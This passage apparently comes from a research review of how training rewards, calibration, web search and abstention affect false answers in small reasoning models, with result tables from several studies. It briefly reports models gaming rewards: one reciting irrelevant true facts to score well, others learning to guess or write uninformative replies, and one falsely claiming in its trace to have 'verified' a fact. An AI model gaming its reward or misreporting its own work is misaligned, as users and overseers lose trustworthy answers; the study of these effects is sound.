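Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning about uncertainty. They told the model with the Brier penalty to skip its analysis, and asked the one with the ordinary reward to write one. These are the average ECEs on the six other tests:

| Reward in training | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 39 |
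| With Brier penalty | 26 | 21 |

Writing the analysis lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5 to 7 points, and changing the reward lowered it by 18 to 20. All four versions reasoned about the question itself before answering, so the comparison does not measure the overall effect of reasoning. It does show that asking a small model trained with the ordinary reward to think about its doubts improves its calibration only slightly.

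The type of training question matters too. Training with the Brier penalty on mathematics problems instead left the model with an ECE of 54 points on SimpleQA and an AUROC of 0.52, meaning its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

In a variant of this experiment, the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by R1, a limited form of distillation. This improved the SimpleQA scores to an ECE of 40 points and an AUROC of 0.60. However, average accuracy on unfamiliar tests fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model had started putting stray numbers in its answers. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%. R1 supplied the analyses but no confidence figures, so the model learned a way of examining doubts from R1 without copying R1's confidence.

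### Confidence in long answers

A reader given a single confidence figure for a whole biography can't tell which claims to check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about a request, list the separate claims it could make, and attach a confidence to each. The software can then drop any claim whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and write the answer from the rest.

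Liu and Wang first tried adding a Brier term to the reinforcement learning reward, much as Damani and colleagues had done for short answers. The trained model gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. Liu and Wang offer two reasons. First, as training made more of the claims true, stating high confidence for everything became a safe strategy. Second, reinforcement learning compares whole responses, and these differed mainly in which claims they made, so the reward gave little information about whether each confidence figure suited its claim.

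Keeping the claims fixed and changing only the confidence worked better. The researchers checked each claim against search results, had a larger model correct the confidence figures and the reasoning behind them, and trained the small model to prefer the corrected version. They then used reinforcement learning to make the claims more accurate, without adjusting the parts of the text that expressed confidence.

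| Test | Original ECE | Trained ECE | Original AUROC | Trained AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (everyday requests) | 16.2 | 13.6 | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| Biographies | 12.4 | 18.9 | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The trained model's confidence was considerably better at ranking true claims above false ones on FactBench, and it also improved on LongFact, where AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669. On biographies, the test closest to the complaints about small reasoning models, its confidence was no better than the original model's. The comparison is inexact because the original's confidence came from token probabilities, while the trained model stated its own. The share of true claims in the biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the researchers didn't measure how much relevant information the biographies still covered. They measured that only on a different test.

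After the model had learned to think and state its confidence, but before the calibration training, its ECE on biographies was 43.8 points and its AUROC was 0.618, both much worse than the original model's. The calibration training then reversed most of this deterioration.

Liu and Wang also applied their method to Qwen3-4B, the smallest reasoning model in any of these four studies. Before training, its AUROC was 0.51 on both FactBench and biographies, so its confidence was almost useless for telling true claims from false ones. Training raised the scores to 0.66 on FactBench and 0.67 on biographies. But only about a quarter of its biographical claims were true even after training, so removing all the doubtful ones might leave little text.

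## What reduces false answers in small reasoning models?

Developers can try to reduce a small model's false answers by letting it look facts up or by changing what its training rewards. The results also help explain the errors. If search removes most of them, the model probably lacked the facts or couldn't recall them. If a new reward removes them while the model's knowledge stays the same, the model was answering too readily.

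### Looking facts up

OpenAI trained the GPT-5 reasoning models to browse the web effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on stored knowledge. It tested them on the LongFact and FActScore prompts. OpenAI found errors in 37.7% of the claims in o4-mini's biographies when the model had no web access, and in 5.1% when it did. The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong without and with web access.

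| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

On biographies, o4-mini's error rate was 13.5 points higher than the larger o3's without web search and slightly lower with it. Most of o4-mini's errors about people therefore involved facts that it lacked or couldn't recall. Search also narrowed the gap between gpt-5-thinking-nano and the full-sized gpt-5-thinking from 4.1 points to 1.1.

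gpt-5-thinking-mini had no gap to close. Even without the web, its error rate on biographies was the same as gpt-5-thinking's, although it answers less than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. It probably leaves out many details that the larger model includes, but OpenAI does not report how many claims each model made.

Missing knowledge also can't explain why o3 made so many errors without the web. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, answers fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o3 (44% against 54%), but it got only 5.6% of its biographical claims wrong, less than a quarter of o3's rate.

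Search did not remove every error. With the same web access, o4-mini's error rate on biographies was still about five times gpt-5-thinking-mini's. In biographies with forty claims each, o4-mini would make about two errors per biography, while gpt-5-thinking-mini would make one in every two or three biographies. On questions about concepts, o4-mini's error rate rose slightly with web access. The remaining errors depend on how a model searches and whether it keeps to what it finds. Small reasoning models can depart from documents they have been given. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by penalising individual unfaithful steps in the trace.

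Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little, because o3 did the grading. A similar automatic grader that OpenAI used on real ChatGPT conversations agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed.

### Checking the facts in the trace

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks only at the final answer, so a model can invent facts in its trace, reach the right answer by luck and earn the full reward. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, added a check on the trace. They trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters, one of them distilled from R1, on factual questions matched with Wikipedia text. Each response earned the sum of three rewards:

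1. Format: 1 point if the reasoning and answer were in the right places, and −1 if not.
2. Answer: 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
3. Facts: GPT-4o-mini split the trace into separate facts and compared each with the Wikipedia text. The reward was the share of facts that the text supported, from 0 to 1.

Under the second rule, a refusal scores 1 point, and a guess with probability *q* of being right scores 2*q* − (1 − *q*) on average. Guessing has a higher average score than refusing only when *q* is above two-thirds.

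The table shows how the distilled model handled 300 SimpleQA questions after several kinds of training, with the published percentages converted to question counts.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| KnowRL without the fact reward | 6 | 182 | 112 |
| KnowRL without the answer reward | 6 | 242 | 52 |
| KnowRL with refusals scored −1 | 3 | 236 | 61 |
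| Supervised fine-tuning | 23 | 250 | 27 |

KnowRL reduced the number of wrong answers by about a quarter, but only because the model refused to answer more often. It got no more questions right, and it still gave wrong answers to 173 of the 178 questions it attempted.

The fact check, the method's distinctive part, contributed little. Removing it added only nine wrong answers, while using it without the answer reward left the model slightly worse than before training. When refusals were penalized as heavily as wrong answers, the benefit disappeared. In that run, refusals rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess, which earned more reward.

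The caution carried over to new material. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, the distilled model's wrong answers fell from 68% to 58%, although the training text was mainly English. Training without the fact reward lowered them further, to 41%. On the English questions, a 14-billion-parameter distilled model's wrong answers fell from 83% to 68%, and refusals again accounted for most of the drop.

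Ren and colleagues repeated the tests with five randomly sampled responses per question. After training, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's average score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 29.3% to 34.0%, so the training did not reduce its mathematical ability. Its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 14 points, from 62% to 48%. The 62% rate before training was about 16 points lower than in the first test, so the change in sampling method lowered the rate about as much as the training did.

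Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), score the trace sentence by sentence. They argue that a reward for right answers alone gives an unreliable training signal on hard questions. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly, the signal's average is proportional to *p* and its variance to *p*(1 − *p*). Its standard deviation relative to its average is therefore

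√((1 − *p*) / *p*)

This ratio is 1 when *p* is 50%, but about 10 when *p* is 1%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal.

Scoring each sentence in the reasoning trace gives the model something to learn from even when every answer is wrong. Vectara's HHEM compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

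Training weights each response by comparing its reward with the group's average, as DeepSeek did for R1, but Li and Ng reverse the weight for some sentences. For example, a contradicted sentence gets −0.8 in a response weighted +0.8, and a supported sentence gets +0.8 in a response weighted −0.8. A false statement therefore becomes less likely even when it led to the right answer.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better in every column.

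| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Mathematics scores rose, though most of the training examples were mathematics problems, which would have raised those scores anyway. Li and Ng's method also did better on both MATH-500 and HaluEval than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture of examples. Using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered the mathematics score.

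The factual gains are harder to interpret. HaluEval gives the model a question with two candidate answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. DeepSeek's distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 11.6% and 14.6%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain scores that far below chance. The models may often have failed to answer in the required format, or may have consistently chosen the false option. A higher score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model recalls more facts.

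On TruthfulQA and the Chinese test HalluQA, a judge model rates each response as truthful or not, and a cautious non-answer might count as truthful. Li and Ng do not report abstentions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The gains on HalluQA suggest the effect extends beyond the English training questions.

### Getting more of a long answer right

A reward for factual accuracy is harder to design for long answers, because a model can avoid errors by writing very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how often existing models made unsupported claims on six sets of prompts. On average, search results did not support 55% of the claims by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, compared with 45% for its non-reasoning model V3. The figures were 62% for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and 49% for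 its non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B.

QwQ-32B also made more supported claims per answer than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), so the extra detail partly offset its lower accuracy. But R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 (27.0 against 30.7) and also got a larger share wrong.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about factual questions. They had it write ten responses to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the most accurate one. For the reinforcement learning that followed, a larger model split each answer into claims and checked them against Google results. The reward was

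reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μB*

Here *F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the importance of detail and overall quality. Even when *λ* is zero, the first term slightly favours longer answers. If every claim is supported, the term is 0.5 for an answer with one claim and 0.91 for an answer with ten.

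The quality term is meant to keep answers relevant. In an early experiment, a model that was asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. That answer scored well for both accuracy and detail.

The table shows how the choice of terms affected the results. The last column gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

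| Terms in the reward | Supported claims, % | Supported, per answer | Unsupported, per answer | Preferred, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, *λ* = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, *λ* = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

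For their main model, the researchers chose the version without the detail term. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the original and 23% more supported ones, so the improvement came not just from making fewer claims. It held on all six test sets. On biographies, supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer and from 26% to 47% of all claims, which still left more than half unsupported.

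In a description of Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a list of notable staff that included the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out the list and added the hospital's street address, which it seems to have learned before this training. Its trace also included a claim that it had "verified" the address before, which it had no means of doing. The accuracy reward covered only the answer, so nothing in training discouraged such false statements in the trace.

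The study tested factual writing and helpfulness, but not mathematics. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on mathematics, using the reasoning model Qwen3-8B trained with a similar reward for the share of supported claims. The model's score on grade-school mathematics barely moved, from 92.8% to 92.2%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. In the other study, GPT-4o also preferred the original model's answers when the reward had no quality term.

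### Abstaining without forgetting

Chen, Asai and colleagues' own method uses a simpler reward. A checker compares the whole response with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradictions, or 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

On its own, that rule would let a model earn full marks by declining everything. To prevent this, training also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. It maximises

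average reward − *β* × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

where KL measures how far the probabilities of different responses have moved. In the ideal solution, right answers and abstentions keep their original proportions while wrong answers become rarer.

Suppose a model answers a familiar question correctly 90% of the time, abstains 2% of the time and is wrong 8% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of correct answers to abstentions the same, the model will be right 98% of the time. On an obscure question, it might start at 1% right, 9% abstaining and 90% wrong, and would end up abstaining 90% of the time. Removing wrong answers can therefore make a model abstain mainly on questions it can't answer, although real training falls well short of this ideal. This only works if the original model already abstains sometimes.

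To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, the researchers tested each model twice, once allowing it to say "I don't know" and once requiring its best guess. The figures are percentages of all questions, before and after training.

| Model and test | Wrong when free to abstain | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 71.2 → 26.8 | 20.2 → 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 50.0 → 28.3 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
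| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 82.2 → 46.6 | 16.4 → 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 55.1 → 37.3 | 44.2 → 42.6 |

Training sharply reduced wrong answers with little loss of correct ones. When free to abstain on PopQA, Qwen3-8B gave 44 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The training prompts were real requests from chatbot users, so abstention carried over to quite different questions.

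Scores on two mathematics tests stayed within 2 points of the originals for both models, partly because the researchers stopped training if any ability score fell by more than 10%. The drift penalty had to be set carefully, because when it was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative replies.

*KARL* (2026) trains models with a reward that accounts for the limits of their knowledge, aiming to reduce wrong answers without losing any right ones. On Natural Questions, it cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 20.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy rose by 4.0% and 3.3%, whereas earlier methods that encouraged abstention had lowered it. Both models kept their reasoning ability on tests that included grade-school mathematics, but neither started out as a reasoning model.

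In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tie the reward more directly to the model's own ability by encouraging "I don't know" when none of its sampled attempts at a question is right. Their measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, and the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions on average. But the tests covered mathematics and common sense rather than obscure facts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for abstaining reduced wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, so the right amount of credit may depend on model size.

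### Facts that a reward can't supply

A reward can only strengthen responses that a model already produces. Suppose a model has never stored a person's birthday and picks dates at random. Sixteen attempts have about a 4% chance of including the right date. Even if one attempt were right and training reinforced it, the model would have learned one birthday, which would not help it answer correctly for anyone else.

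The results fit the view that this training doesn't add facts to a model. KnowRL's distilled model got five questions right before training and five after, and the Qwen3 models guessed no more accurately after learning to abstain. Accuracy did rise with *KARL* and with MARGO, the training method meant to keep reasoning from turning correct direct answers into wrong ones. The most likely reason is better recall of facts the models already stored, since reinforcement learning has improved recall in other small models without teaching them the tested facts. Majority voting and rewards for calibrated confidence don't add facts either.

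In Ren and colleagues' comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the distilled model's right answers from 5 to 23 out of 300, more than any other method, but the model also refused fewer questions and gave 16 more wrong answers. The training may have taught the model new facts, since example answers can contain facts it has never produced, or it may have helped the model express facts it had already stored.

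For questions about obscure people, search can help a small model much more than a better reward can. Without search or better recall, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model would have to refuse 295 of those 300 questions to avoid giving any false answers.
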